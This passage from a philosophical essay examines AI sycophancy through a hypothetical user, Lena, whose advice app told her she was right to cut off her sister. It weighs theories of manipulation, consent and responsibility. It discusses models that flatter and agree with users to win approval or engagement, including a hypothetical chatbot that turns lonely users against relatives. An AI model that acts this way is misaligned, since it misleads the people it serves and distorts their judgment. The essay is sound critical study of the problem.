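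The 2021 conditions still describe someone with aims, so Klenk replaces aims with functions to extend the account to machines. Some websites make it easy to start a subscription and tedious to cancel one. The function of this design is to keep customers from leaving, whatever its designers intended. A video recommender likewise has the function of keeping people watching. Such an influence is not accidental, because its effect explains why it is there. On the functional reading, it is manipulative if revealing reasons is not part of its function.

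Klenk also discusses a close parallel to variant A. Some software shows different versions of a web page to different visitors and automatically adopts whichever sells most. The page's owner may want only an effective page and never look at the winning version. If that version tricks visitors, Klenk thinks the owner may count as acting manipulatively, because the owner is indifferent to how the page influences people. Under an account that requires an intention to trick people, the owner would not count as acting manipulatively.

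Approval training fits the account unusually well. Training promotes an answer for showing Lena her reasons only to the extent that raters reward this. The tendency to agree exists because agreement scored well, so its function is to win approval, in the same sense that a heart's function is to pump blood.

In the 2024 article, Klenk treated chatbots optimised for effective influence as a possible future development. The chatbots that Chai and Meta have trained for engagement already fit that description.

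### Whether the indifference account covers too much

Under the functional reading, even an assistant's good answers seem manipulative. Suppose raters reward an answer that lays out both sides of Lena's quarrel. Training promotes it because it scored well, just as it would have promoted flattery that scored well. Klenk accepts the same conclusion about Gorin's politician, who offers voters sound arguments only because they win votes. But if every answer from an approval-trained assistant is manipulative, we can no longer use the word to distinguish answers that help people from those that mislead them. Klenk acknowledges this risk and says such a result would not be helpful.

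Asking why the developer chose approval as its measure resolves the problem. Suppose a lecturer uses students' ratings to improve her course because she thinks they show whether students are learning. She is not indifferent to their learning, but she would be if she discovered that students gave the highest ratings to the lectures that taught them least and kept pursuing high ratings. A developer can likewise use approval as imperfect evidence that answers help people, and add other signals where it expects approval to mislead. It shows indifference if it learns that approval is no longer a reliable sign that answers give people good reasons and carries on as before, or if it never cares enough to check. This reading extends Klenk's account, but it keeps the focus on why the influencer chose the method, and it does not count all approval training as manipulative.

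Honest selling is another problem for the account. A shopkeeper who accurately describes a coat's lining, purely because accurate descriptions sell coats, chooses her method for its effect. Klenk agrees that very many economic exchanges count as manipulative on this account, which can also treat coercion as a form of manipulation with further features such as force. Klenk replies that manipulation is not always objectionable. This reply is consistent, but it makes calling something manipulative a weaker accusation. If the honest shopkeeper and Lena's app are both manipulative, a critic has to explain why the app's indifference is wrong and the shopkeeper's is harmless.

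Entertainment is a harder case for Kenton and colleagues' definition. A joke may work by briefly giving the listener a false belief, and a sad story plays on the reader's emotions, so a model rewarded for either could meet the definition. They concede that it may be too wide, but suggest that it might not cover some of these cases if the model makes clear that it is providing entertainment. They still prefer a wide definition because, for safety, they would rather know about too many kinds of influence than too few. Klenk objects that a wide definition would burden designers with too many requirements.

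The indifference account can be more lenient about entertainment because it covers reasons for feelings as well as for actions. A good joke gives people a reason to be amused, and a comedian who chooses it because it is funny is not indifferent to that reason. Canned laughter more plausibly counts as manipulation, because producers add it to get laughs whether or not the joke deserves them. Lena's app resembles canned laughter if it reassures people regardless of how they behaved.

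### Judging the reply or its effect on the user

We can also assess a reply without examining anyone's state of mind. Tarsney, in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, proposes that a statement is manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, and deceptive if it leads them away from the beliefs they would endorse under those conditions. If the conditions include hearing the sister's side and thinking calmly, Lena would probably not have endorsed a year of silence, in which case the reply was manipulative. The test gives the same result whether the developer was ignorant, careless or calculating.

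The test depends on where a reply leads, so identical replies can get different results. If Lena's sister had been cruel for years, Lena might have endorsed the break under any conditions, and the reply would not have manipulated her into it. It might still have been deceptive if it made her surer than she would have been under the test's conditions. An honest adviser who made a reasonable mistake can also fail the test. Tarsney argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than people ordinarily apply to one another, which makes this result easier to accept for a product that answers many people than for a friend. But the test doesn't identify a manipulator, so someone deciding whether to complain to the developer needs a further argument.

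Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, reaches a similar position by separating acting manipulatively from being manipulated. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago tricks Othello into believing that his wife has been unfaithful. Klenk argues that if Iago turned out to be a machine, whatever was wrong with Othello's state of mind would still be wrong. If Othello had formed the same belief because of a bad dream, the belief would have been tragic but not manipulated. On this view, behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the right way.

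This challenges the step from the defence's premises to its conclusion. Lena could have been manipulated even if neither the model nor the developer acted manipulatively, provided that the flattering reply denied her something she was entitled to. An advice service may, for example, owe its users an honest attempt at advice. But a critic who argues this way has to show first that the reply was unjust, and can't then cite the manipulation as proof of that.

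### What changes when the developer measures the effect

A developer can measure the tendency without becoming a manipulator. Suppose it finds that its model agrees too readily, but the only available remedy makes the model contradict users who are right. It keeps the model for now and works on a better remedy. It foresees that some users will become overconfident, but its plan does not rely on their overconfidence. It is also neither reckless nor indifferent, because it takes the risk for a defensible reason that concerns the quality of the advice.

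The developer in variant B knows the same thing but acts on it for a different reason. Before the measurement, the model's tendency to agree could have been an accident of training. Afterwards, the model goes on agreeing with people partly because someone decided that it should, on the grounds that agreement brings users back. The decision also undermines the claim that the developer wanted only a product people like, because the developer now knows one of the ways the product gets people to like it.

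If manipulation requires an intention to mislead, a developer can avoid the charge by not measuring anything. This is a serious drawback of requiring intention, at least for judging companies. Baron's and Klenk's views give less protection to developers who deliberately stay ignorant. Kenton and colleagues warned in 2021 that training could lead a model to manipulate people into giving it better feedback, and experiments have since repeatedly documented sycophancy. A developer that now trains on approval without checking for sycophancy can hardly claim it was unaware of the risk.

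OpenAI's situation in April 2025 fell between variants A and B, because the company had warnings but no measurement. On Baron's view, this looks close to recklessness. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, which is evidence against lasting indifference.

The table shows whom each view would call the manipulator in variants A and B.

| View | Variant A | Variant B |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to lead astray required | No one | The developer, if its plan relies on users' mistakes |
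| Baron | The developer, if it ignored a risk it was aware of; otherwise no one | The developer |
| Manne | No one, unless the developer's staff had a motive they did not admit to themselves | The developer, if it wants users misled, consciously or not |
| Kenton and colleagues | The model | The model |
| Carroll and colleagues, if all four features are required | The model, if it reliably acts on its incentive and the influence is covert and harmful | The same |
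| Pepp and colleagues | The model, in a looser sense | The same |
| Nyholm | No one, though the model's influence is manipulation-like | The same, unless the developer has the intention |
| Klenk | The model, by its function; also the developer, if it disregarded whether answers reveal reasons | The model and the developer |
| Tarsney | The reply is manipulative, but the test names no manipulator | The same |

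"The developer" in the table is a company, and each employee may know only part of what it is doing. One person might measure how often the model agrees, another might see that more users are returning, and a third might approve the release. Klenk discusses Sean Parker, a former president of Facebook, who said the company knew it was exploiting "a vulnerability in human psychology". Even with such an admission, Klenk finds only a tenuous connection between the company's intention and its influence on any one user, which is a reason to look at the design's function instead.

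The answer is more direct in Variant B, where someone with authority over the model knew that it flattered people and that flattery brought them back, and chose to keep it that way. That choice is enough to attribute the plan to the company, even if most of the people who built the model knew nothing about it. How much blame each of them deserves is a separate question.

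## When flattery wrongs a user who wants it

A developer that keeps its model agreeable to bring users back, as in variant B, still has a moral defence. Cheng and colleagues found that people prefer agreeable answers and trust them more. Some users ask for them outright. Adults may choose a gentle doctor over a blunt one, and a company that refused them the same choice in an advice app would be putting its judgment of what is good for them in place of their own. Shaoshuai Meng, in the letter to *Science* that Simanaitis quotes, adds that less sycophantic assistants may seem less empathetic and less usable.

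Much of this defence is right, because comfort is valuable and speaking gently to a grieving friend does not wrong her. But the defence depends on choice, so it applies to Lena only if she chose what she got.

### What a user's preference covers

Lena may enjoy reading that she was right, and a thumbs-up records only that enjoyment. On reflection, she might still not want an adviser that tends to agree with her. A house buyer hopes to hear that the roof is sound, but she would not hire a surveyor who passes every roof. The good news pleases her because she believes the surveyor would have reported bad news too.

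The advisers in the earlier calculation of Lena's confidence show how far these preferences can diverge. Suppose 100 people in her position all follow the advice they get, and half of them were right to break off contact. The impartial adviser says "you were right" to 80% of those who were and 20% of those who were not. This gives 50 people the answer they hoped for, and 80 do the right thing. An app that agrees with 86% of people whatever they did pleases 86, but only 50 do the right thing, which is no better than tossing a coin. The more realistic app, which agrees with 95% of those who were right and 51% of those who were not, pleases 73, and 72 do the right thing.

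Someone who mainly wants to act well, and who doesn't yet know which half she belongs to, should choose the impartial adviser. The same person may well give a higher rating to the app's answer once she has read it. (Someone who mainly wants comfort could reasonably choose the app from the start.)

People also have trouble telling flattery from honesty. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *AI Chatbots and Trust*, points to a finding that participants considered sycophantic and objective replies equally neutral. In one example, a user had spent two years pretending to their girlfriend to be unemployed, and the model attributed this to a genuine desire to understand the relationship. The wording is calm and contains no gushing praise. A participant who preferred such a reply was not knowingly choosing flattery over honesty, because both replies looked honest.

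Many people who think about the tendency itself reject it. *Can't help falling in love… with a bot*, an analysis of YouTube comments about AI companions, found that commenters with otherwise different views shared a worry that companions affirm people and never challenge them. One wrote, "I would not want a relationship that validated everything for me". But the same collection of comments contains evidence on the other side, and people who comment on videos about AI romance may not resemble people who ask for advice about a quarrel. People who have thought about the tendency probably differ in their opinions of it, and a developer can't infer those opinions from clicks.

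### Consent to a flattering setting

In variant D, Lena asked for support and said she did not want a verdict. The app could therefore tell her that her hurt was understandable, but telling her she was right went beyond what she had agreed to, however welcome it was.

A more explicit agreement would give the company a better defence. If the app offered a setting labelled "always takes your side" and Lena switched it on, she would be giving up her claim to an impartial opinion, much as someone preparing for a hearing might ask a friend to argue only her side. This would count as consent only if she knew roughly what the setting did, and a label such as "warm" would not tell her. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models for warmth made them less accurate, and a user who picks a warm setting for its tone has not agreed to more mistakes about medicine.

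Consent is also limited in scope and time. A setting that Lena chose on a bad evening should not determine how the assistant answers six months later, when she asks whether to contest her mother's will. She needs to be able to withdraw her consent, and flattery can make it harder to see why she should. If an assistant kept flattering the Reddit users who wrote standing instructions asking to be challenged, it would be acting against their stated wishes.

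Finally, consent doesn't stop flattery from working. In the experiment with warning labels, people who knew that an assistant was sycophantic were just as susceptible to it. Someone who orders a third drink knowing that it will affect her is still affected. Her consent may mean that the bartender doesn't wrong her by serving it, but it doesn't make her safe to drive. Lena's consent likewise answers only a complaint she might make herself, not one from her sister, who agreed to nothing and bears much of the loss.

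### Preferences that the assistant has changed

The appeal to choice also depends on users' preferences existing independently of the assistant. But an assistant can earn more approval by changing what people like as well as by giving better answers.

Imagine that Lena likes a challenge at first, and would rate a doubting reply 7 out of 10 and an agreeing one 6. After a year with an assistant that always agrees, she rates the doubting reply 4 and the agreeing one 8. If she had instead spent the year with an assistant that questioned her, she would have rated the doubting reply 8 and the agreeing one 5. Either way, she ends the year getting the kind of reply she now prefers, and rates it 8. A developer who wants only to satisfy her later preferences has no reason to choose one assistant over the other.

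Lena's original preferences would favour the challenging assistant by 7 to 6, but original preferences don't always deserve priority. A good teacher doesn't wrong a child who finds chess dull by getting her to love it. A more useful test is whether a person could accept the change if she knew how it came about. Lena could easily accept that good questions had taught her to like being questioned, but she would find it harder to accept that she had come to dislike questions because she spent a year mistaking agreement for judgment.

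Researchers have reasons to expect such changes but little direct evidence of them. Cheng and colleagues argue in their preprint that because users prefer flattering models, they will rely on them more and training will favour them. Katherine Atwell of Northeastern University says in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* that people may grow more dependent on validation over time. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions that develop in conversations with AI, suggests that feeling understood may lead people to accept what an assistant tells them, whatever the content. It also notes that users in mental health settings experience validating replies as positive. If both points are correct, people value a feeling that weakens their judgment.

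There is better evidence that agreement changes what people want from each other. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people were less willing to repair a conflict after a single conversation with an agreeing AI than after one with a critical AI. If Lena returns a month later and says she wants no contact with her sister, an app that supports the decision because she wants it may be deferring to a wish it helped create.

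### How wrong manipulation might be

If Lena did not choose the flattery, her choice cannot be used to defend it, but that does not show that the flattery wronged her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing the location of a bomb. If manipulation were absolutely wrong, he would be acting wrongly however many lives he saved, which few philosophers accept. If it is pro tanto wrong, it always counts morally against an act but can be outweighed. Saving the lives outweighs it here, though he would still have a moral reason to use an honest method if one would work. If its wrongness is merely defeasible, manipulation is presumed wrong, but in some circumstances, such as a bluff at poker, it is not wrong at all.

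Marcia Baron combines the last two ideas. She thinks that the presumption against manipulation sometimes fails entirely, and that where it holds, the wrong is pro tanto, meaning other considerations can outweigh it.

### Cohen's defence of everyday manipulation

Shlomo Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, rejects even the presumption that manipulation is wrong. Deception, exploitation and disrespect for autonomy can each make an act wrong, but Cohen argues that none of them is present in every case of manipulation, so manipulation as such is not pro tanto wrong. Cohen also argues that it is not typically bad, because it works as a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate and understand one another where argument would be useless or make things worse.

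Cohen describes an ordinary morning full of manipulation, including a big smile for a grouchy landlord and a slightly dramatised excuse for a touchy colleague. Cohen also lists saying what the other person wants to hear as a typical form of manipulation. In the chapter *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, Cohen adds that politeness and the protection of privacy often depend on such influence, which can therefore express respect. On this view, manipulation has a bad name because people judge it by its most extreme examples.

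The argument relies on Cohen's account of manipulation as a cluster concept with ten features, none of them strictly necessary. They are united by the metaphor of a manipulator operating a person as if she were a mechanism. The table applies the features to Lena's app in variant B and to a tactful friend who privately thinks Lena was too harsh. The friend says anyone would have been hurt and keeps her opinion to herself that evening. A few days later, she asks what Lena's sister said when she apologised.

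| Feature | The app in variant B | The tactful friend |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to operate her like a mechanism | Yes, if the developer relies on a predictable reaction | Slight; she chooses words that will calm Lena |
| Strength of the intention | Strong; the developer keeps the tendency after measuring it | Weak |
| Getting into her head | Yes | Yes |
| Exploiting a psychological weakness | Yes, her wish to hear that she was right | Hardly; she soothes Lena without taking advantage |
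| Bypassing or subverting rational control | Yes, by making her too confident | Only for the evening |
| Lack of transparency | Lena can't see how readily it agrees | The friend hides her opinion for a few days |
| Effect on the target | A loss that she regrets | Probably good |
| Done for the influencer's sake | Yes | No |
| Making her a pawn in a larger plan | Partly; she is one of many users the company wants to keep | No |
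| Influence of a kind she would not expect | Yes, from a source of advice | No; people expect tact from friends |

The app has nearly all the features, while the friend has only a few, mostly to a slight degree. A surprise party involves secrecy, a plan and an unsuspecting target, yet it usually wrongs nobody, so the number of features does not measure how wrong an act is. Cohen's theory still distinguishes the app from the harmless examples that support the general defence of manipulation.

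The comparison with a lubricant also fits the app poorly. Tact makes it easier for people to go on dealing with each other, and the friend's tact preserves a friendship in which she can be frank a few days later. The app's agreement made Lena's conversation with it pleasant but made it harder for her to deal with her sister. Lena needed some friction over the quarrel. The psychologist Anat Perry tells Scientific American that the friction people meet when they ask others for advice does not feel good but teaches them something.

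### Harm and autonomy

Harm is the most obvious explanation of what is wrong, but it seems incomplete, because almost everyone would still have some objection if the manipulation happened to benefit its target. In Lena's case, the app contributed to a break that hurt both her and her sister. If her sister had been cruel for years, Lena might have flourished after the break, even though the app's answer would have been no more careful.

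*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives a welfare argument against manipulation that doesn't require every case to cause harm. Manipulation replaces the choice of the person whose life is affected, who probably knows most about it, with the choice of an outsider who knows less. This fits Lena's case only in part. She had known her sister all her life and the app had read one message, but the developer didn't replace her choice with its own, because it had no wish for her to cut her sister off. Instead, its product made her worse at using what she knew.

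A second explanation is that manipulation undermines autonomy, a person's ability to run her own life. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two objections from Sarah Buss. First, manipulation leaves the choice with the target, and usually depends on her making it. Lena, for example, decided for herself to block her sister's number. Second, autonomous people would not reject every manipulative influence, because some are valuable. Buss's best-known example is courtship, which might not work if people didn't charm one another and hide their faults.

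The first objection assumes that autonomy only means making one's own choices. A traveller with a false map also chooses her own route, but she is less able to get where she wants to go. Lena wanted to know whether she had treated her sister fairly, and misplaced confidence made that harder. As for courtship, people know that admirers flatter and can make some allowance for it. A person who accepts flattery from an admirer need not accept it from a surveyor or an adviser.

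Autonomy still can't explain every case, since manipulation can support a choice someone has already made freely. The Encyclopedia describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into keeping to her decision may help her autonomy more than harm it. Most people would think the friend justified, but would also think it better to help her honestly if that were possible. The same judgment would apply to an app that exaggerated to keep her away from the partner.

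### Using a person's judgment as a means

Massimo Renzo accepts that the target of manipulation still chooses and responds to reasons. He argues that manipulation wrongs her because it turns this agency against itself and makes it serve the manipulator's ends. This is a special way of using a person as a means, because it uses her capacity to act for reasons.

In variant B, the company benefits because Lena thinks about her situation, concludes that the advice was good and comes back for more. The plan relies on her judgment, and would fail if she stopped judging the advice or judged it accurately. This assumes that users return because they mistake agreement for an honest opinion, not just because they find it pleasant. Renzo thinks well-meant manipulation is also wrong, because it imposes an end on someone, even if that end is her own happiness. This objection would apply to a deployer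 in variant C that manipulated upset people because it sincerely believed they needed an ally.

In *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means*, Pauline Kleingeld (2024) defends a reading of Kant on which using someone "merely as a means" depends on actual consent and on the attitude of the person who uses them. Everyone knows that a company wants to keep its subscribers, and by signing up Lena accepts that it will profit from her, but not that it may do so by distorting her judgment. If she had knowingly chosen the setting that always took her side, the company could still profit from her without using her merely as a means.

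Robert Noggle argues more simply that manipulation is bad because it induces mistakes, and mistakes are bad. This covers Lena's overconfidence, but a misprinted timetable also induces mistakes without manipulating anyone. Renzo's account can explain why people who discover flattery often feel betrayed, but Noggle's does not.

### Flattery as a vice

In a summary for Bentley University's *Philosophy Research Colloquium*, the philosopher Cody Turner describes AI sycophancy as an Aristotelian vice that harms individuals and liberal-democratic institutions, both morally and epistemically (in people's knowledge and judgment). Aristotle distinguished the obsequious person, who wants to please everyone and has no further aim, from the flatterer, who pleases people for gain. Turner and the philosopher Nir Eisikovits argue that AI sycophancy can take either form.

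The distinction matches the variants of Lena's case quite well. In variant A, the model pleases her without anyone having planned to profit from it, whereas in variant B a company has planned to. A model may have no character, and therefore no vices, but one can still ask whether it behaves like an obsequious person and whether the company's policy is that of a flatterer.

They also argue that sycophancy rules out true Aristotelian friendship with an AI, because such friends care about each other's good for its own sake, which sometimes requires saying unwelcome things. This criticism applies more strongly to companion apps than to Lena's, since she wanted advice and not a friend. Turner also calls sycophancy a uniquely intractable problem because it is rooted in the human bias towards validation. That bias gives developers a lasting temptation, but sycophancy can still be reduced, as Sharma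 and colleagues showed when they changed a preference model's selections by asking for truthful answers.

### Which right approval training would infringe

Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is never wrong in itself, and that when it is wrong, this is because it infringes some other right of the target's. Lawyers, negotiators and people playing games manipulate one another, and Gibert thinks they can do so without wronging anyone. *Manipulation in Work and Play*, a reply to Gibert, objects that people disagree about whether these tactics are acceptable in court or in business, so intuitions about them prove little. It adds that the more serious question is whether manipulation is wrong by default.

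Even someone who rejects Gibert's view has to take up its challenge, which is to name what the user was entitled to. Several rights might explain the wrong done to Lena:

- **A right not to be deceived.** A company that advertises impartial advice while knowing that its model sides with almost everyone infringes this right. In variant A, the company may believe its own advertisement.
- **A right over her data.** The company may have used her clicks to learn what pleases people, but it could use the same clicks to improve its advice, so this right does not single out flattery.
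- **A right to the service on offer.** If the app presents itself as a source of advice, Lena can expect an honest attempt at advice. An answer that would have been the same however she had behaved is not one.

The right to the service on offer is the most promising, because it does not depend on any theory of manipulation. It also applies in variant A, just as a customer who buys a faulty kettle has grounds for complaint even if the maker knew nothing of the fault. The idea resembles Patricia Greenspan's suggestion that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship, and those terms differ between an adviser, an opponent at cards and a lover.

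It has a gap, though. The owner of a free chatbot might promise users nothing except company, while the chatbot learns which replies bring lonely people back and encourages them to think badly of their relatives because that keeps them returning. These users have no claim to advice that nobody offered them. On Gibert's view, either the owner infringes some other right of theirs or the owner does not wrong them. Renzo can object directly to how the owner uses these people's judgment, which is a reason to think that the wrong is more than the infringement of another right.

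### When seeking approval is innocent

Baron's combined view handles these cases best. The presumption against flattery fails when a user understands what she is getting and wants it, and nobody else is seriously harmed. For example, a runner has no grounds for complaint if she turns on a setting that makes the assistant call her magnificent before a race. A developer may also use approval as evidence that its assistant's answers help, provided it checks whether they do.

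If a user mistakes flattery for an honest opinion, the presumption holds, and flattering her is pro tanto wrong if a company relies on her mistake or does not care about it. Something more important can outweigh this wrong. If Lena wrote at two in the morning that she had ruined her family and could not go on, an exaggerated reassurance that kept her talking might be justified. Such cases are probably rarer than they seem, because the assistant can usually say something both comforting and true, such as that she doesn't have to settle anything tonight.

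Nothing comparable outweighs the wrong in variant B. Users' pleasure in the answers counts for something, but an app could be kind without misleading them, and the company's income doesn't justify leaving them misled about their families. Variant C is just as bad if the deployer secretly instructs the model to take the user's side in order to sell subscriptions, but it may be innocent if users knowingly choose a service that takes their side. In variant A, Renzo's objection fails because nobody has planned to use Lena's judgment, but she may still have a complaint that she did not get the advice on offer.

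Cohen and Gibert can both condemn variant B, Cohen because it involves exploitation and Gibert because it infringes a right. They disagree with Baron and Renzo about whether the manipulation itself adds to the wrong. The disagreement matters most when the flattery does no harm. If Lena's sister really had been cruel, and the free chatbot that promised only company had told Lena she was right, Lena would have lost nothing and received everything she was promised. Gibert would have to identify another right that was infringed or say that nobody had wronged her. For Renzo, Lena would still have a complaint, because the chatbot's owner used her judgment for its own purposes and would have done so even if her sister had been kind.

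## Whether a manipulated user is less responsible

Lena's sister has a grievance too, probably against Lena, who blocked her number and stayed away for a year. Lena might answer that an app had manipulated her. Whether her sister should then judge her less harshly depends on what makes someone responsible for an act. Causing harm is not enough. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect may not be to blame for it.

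Philosophers usually hold that a person is to blame for an act only if she acted freely enough (the control condition) and knew enough about what she was doing (the knowledge condition). Someone who normally meets both conditions can still have an excuse for a particular act, as when a passenger treads on someone's foot because the bus braked. An exemption goes further and applies when nobody could reasonably demand better of the person at the time. P. F. Strawson, whose 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment" shaped much of the modern debate, had in mind children and people with severe mental illness, among others. Gary Watson later supplied the terms "excuse" and "exemption".

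The argument for going easier on Lena runs as follows:

1. A person is less to blame for an act if she had less control over it or knew less about it.
2. Manipulation reduces a person's control or her knowledge.
3. So a manipulated user is less to blame for what she does as a result.

The first premise holds only if the loss of control or knowledge was not the person's own fault. A driver who takes a medicine that she knows will make her drowsy has no control once she falls asleep at the wheel, but she is still to blame because she knowingly took the risk. The second premise fails when the manipulation made no difference. If Lena had blocked her sister's number before she opened the app, the flattery could not excuse her for blocking it. The premise also fails when a manipulator gives only sound advice, like the patient liar in Gorin's example, who left his victim better informed.

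### Reprogrammed minds

Philosophers have written a lot about manipulation and responsibility, but mostly about interference far more drastic than flattery. They use such cases to test whether anyone could be responsible if determinism is true, meaning that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future.

In Derk Pereboom's best-known argument, Professor Plum kills a man in four stories. In the first, neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish and ensures that he decides to kill. In the second, they have programmed him in advance to reason this way. In the third, growing up in a selfish society has given him the same tendencies. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. Plum seems blameless in the first story, and Pereboom finds no relevant difference between any story and the next. He concludes that Plum is blameless in the fourth, and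 that the same would be true of everyone else in such a world. Michael McKenna starts from the fourth story instead. He argues that an open-minded person should begin undecided about whether the ordinary Plum is blameless, and should therefore end up undecided about the Plum whom the neuroscientists control.

Alfred Mele's cases involve a change of character. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, by De Marco and Cyr, recounts one about Sally, who is among the kindest people on earth. While she sleeps, psychologists replace her values with those of a killer named Chuck. She wakes wanting to kill a neighbour, finds that the wish fits her new values, and kills him that afternoon. Chuck, however, had freely set out to become wholeheartedly cruel. Many people blame Chuck for his killing but not Sally for hers, although their motives at the time were much alike.

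John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza can explain this difference. They hold that a person is responsible for an act if it came from a way of deciding that is her own and that responds moderately well to reasons. She need not recognise every good reason, but her responses must form an understandable pattern. If she accepts one reason as sufficient, for example, she must accept a stronger one too. A hypnotised person fails this test because she would do the same thing whatever reasons there were. Sally might pass it, since she thinks her plan through and would drop it if she expected to get caught. But her way of deciding is not her own, because the psychologists produced it.

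### Why ordinary manipulation differs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation calls such wholesale interference "global manipulation" and raises the question of whether everyday tactics might do something similar on a smaller scale. Few philosophers have looked into this, though the entry names two exceptions, Long (2014) and Patrick Todd (2013).

Todd observes that neuroscientists who steer a man through a chip in his brain manipulate him in the sense that an engineer manipulates the controls of a machine. They have no personal dealings with him, and it would be odd to call them manipulative people. Everyday manipulators work through conversation and depend on the other person's own responses. Lena's app did not replace her values. She still cared about loyalty and fairness after she read the reply, but she had become surer that they supported her side.

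De Marco and Cyr note that in the free-will debate, people rarely doubt that the victim meets the knowledge condition. Sally knows that she is killing a man, and the debate is about her control. Lena's case differs here too, because the flattery mainly affected what she thought she knew. Intuitions about Sally therefore give little guidance about Lena.

Lena kept control by Fischer and Ravizza's standard, since she would probably have gone if a relative had rung to say that her sister was in hospital. Other users evidently keep control too. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, half the people who had read an agreeing reply still apologised or admitted fault in the message they wrote. The objection that Lena still chose therefore has some merit. But it establishes only that she had control, and someone in control can still have an excuse. A cook who serves peanuts to an allergic guest because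 a jar was mislabelled has also chosen what to serve, and she has an excellent excuse.

Responsibility may also be a matter of degree. Montminy and Tinney argue that Plum deserves less blame in the first story because doing the right thing was harder for him than for most people. Taylor Cyr also thinks that some victims of manipulation are responsible, but less so than other people. Todd has argued that philosophers who think determinism would rule out responsibility need only show that manipulation lessens it. *Manipulation and mitigation* examines this proposal. For Lena, the weaker claim that manipulation lessens responsibility is the plausible one. The app made it harder for her to pick up the phone, though not nearly as hard as the neuroscientists made it for Plum to spare White.

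The free-will cases also help to show that a manipulated person's excuse doesn't depend on there being a manipulator. In a variation on Sally's story, an electromagnetic storm changes the values of a gentle woman called Natalie, who then kills her neighbour. People who excuse Sally will probably excuse Natalie, although nobody manipulated her. Similarly, a careful counsellor who honestly misjudged the quarrel could have left Lena just as sure that she was right, with just as good an excuse. In variants A, B and C she reads the same words and has the same reasons to believe them, so her excuse is equally good in all three, whether or not anyone behind the app was manipulating her.

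Some philosophers disagree, and hold that a victim is less responsible because of how her act relates to the manipulator. This view is most plausible when the manipulator planned the act, as Plum's neuroscientists did. The developer in variant B wanted Lena to come back to the app and did not plan anything involving her sister.

### What Lena knew

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) lists four things a person may have to be aware of to be blameworthy: what she is doing, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives. Lena knew that she was blocking her sister and that she could have called instead. She could foresee that her sister would be hurt, though perhaps not that the silence would last a year or how much she herself would lose. (Philosophers disagree about whether she must have foreseen this particular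 harm or only harm of this general kind.) The app mainly affected her view of the act's moral significance, by making her surer that she was entitled to do it.

This makes her excuse weaker than in the earlier example of the false report. There she doesn't know that her message never went out, and hardly anyone would blame her for that. In the main case she had the important facts. She had mentioned the two apologies herself, and her mistake was to give them too little weight.

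Philosophers disagree about whether moral mistakes excuse people. Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman argue that they excuse people just as factual mistakes do, provided the person is not to blame for making them. Rosen thinks it unfair to blame someone who blamelessly believes there is no compelling moral reason against what she does. Elizabeth Harman, Nomy Arpaly and Matthew Talbert reply that blame depends on how much concern for other people an act shows, whatever the person believed about right and wrong. A slaveholder who beats a slave shows contempt for him even if the slaveholder has never doubted that slavery is permissible.

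Lena does moderately well by either standard. She asked whether she had been right, which someone indifferent to her sister would not have done, unless she only hoped to hear yes. But her sister had tried to apologise twice, and Lena needed no theory to see that this called for some response.

Lena was also not certain. In the earlier calculation, she was 80% confident that she was right after hearing the app's verdict, when she should have been 50% or 65% confident. She therefore still believed there was a 20% chance that she was treating her sister unfairly. Alexander Guerrero argues that a person who is unsure whether an act is permissible can be to blame for going ahead, even if her uncertainty is not her fault, because people are morally required to hold back when others may be harmed. A 20% chance of wrongly cutting off her sister was a serious risk to take when a phone call would have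 reduced it. The flattery made the risk seem smaller to Lena, which reduces her blame, but she still knew of a substantial risk and still bears much of the blame.

### What she could have been expected to find out

Ignorance excuses less, or not at all, if it is the person's own fault. Holly Smith calls an act that causes such ignorance a "benighting act". An employee who throws away the safety manual unread commits one, and may be to blame when he later presses the wrong button. Lena would have committed one if three friends had told her to call her sister and she had then asked the app in order to get a different answer.

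Rosen, Zimmerman and Neil Levy draw a radical conclusion from the idea that ignorance is culpable only when it comes from an earlier blameworthy act. If that act was also done in ignorance, we have to look for a still earlier one, and the search can end only at something the person did while knowing it was wrong. Nothing suggests that Lena knowingly did wrong by consulting an advice app, so on this view she is probably not to blame at all. But the same reasoning would clear a great many people who never question themselves, so most philosophers suspect it contains a mistake.

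William FitzPatrick's standard is more usable. He asks what someone could reasonably have been expected to do to inform herself, given her abilities and the opportunities her society gave her. Her ignorance is culpable if she failed to do it because of faults such as laziness, arrogance or self-indulgence. Levy objects that people with these faults don't see them as faults, and so have no reason, from their own point of view, to correct them. Rudy, in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, argues that the strict view relies on too narrow an idea of control. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that people can be to blame for ignorance if they were capable of knowing better and faced no significant obstacle. Flattery is such an obstacle to some extent, because a person who has just been told she is right has less reason to keep asking.

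By FitzPatrick's standard, an ordinary user can't be expected to know how often a model agrees with people who are in the wrong, or that raters' preferences made it do so. But even without technical knowledge, she could be expected to know that she had told only her own side of the quarrel with her sister, and that an adviser can't settle a quarrel after hearing only one side.

This partly supports the complaint that she should have distrusted such easy agreement. Todd makes a similar point about a man who wears cologne on a date. If it works, his date can't complain of manipulation, because she knew or should have known that people do such things on dates, and could have taken precautions. But the comparison depends on a shared understanding of what happens on dates, whereas an app that offers advice leads users to expect that it won't manipulate them. *Socializing Responsibility* argues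 that people can believe something false without any intellectual fault, because society supplies the signs they use to judge what is reliable, and that institutions may then be responsible for what individuals fail to know. A calm tone and the word "advice" are such signs. As more people learn that assistants flatter, users will have less excuse for being taken in, though this may happen later for a retired teacher than for a programmer.

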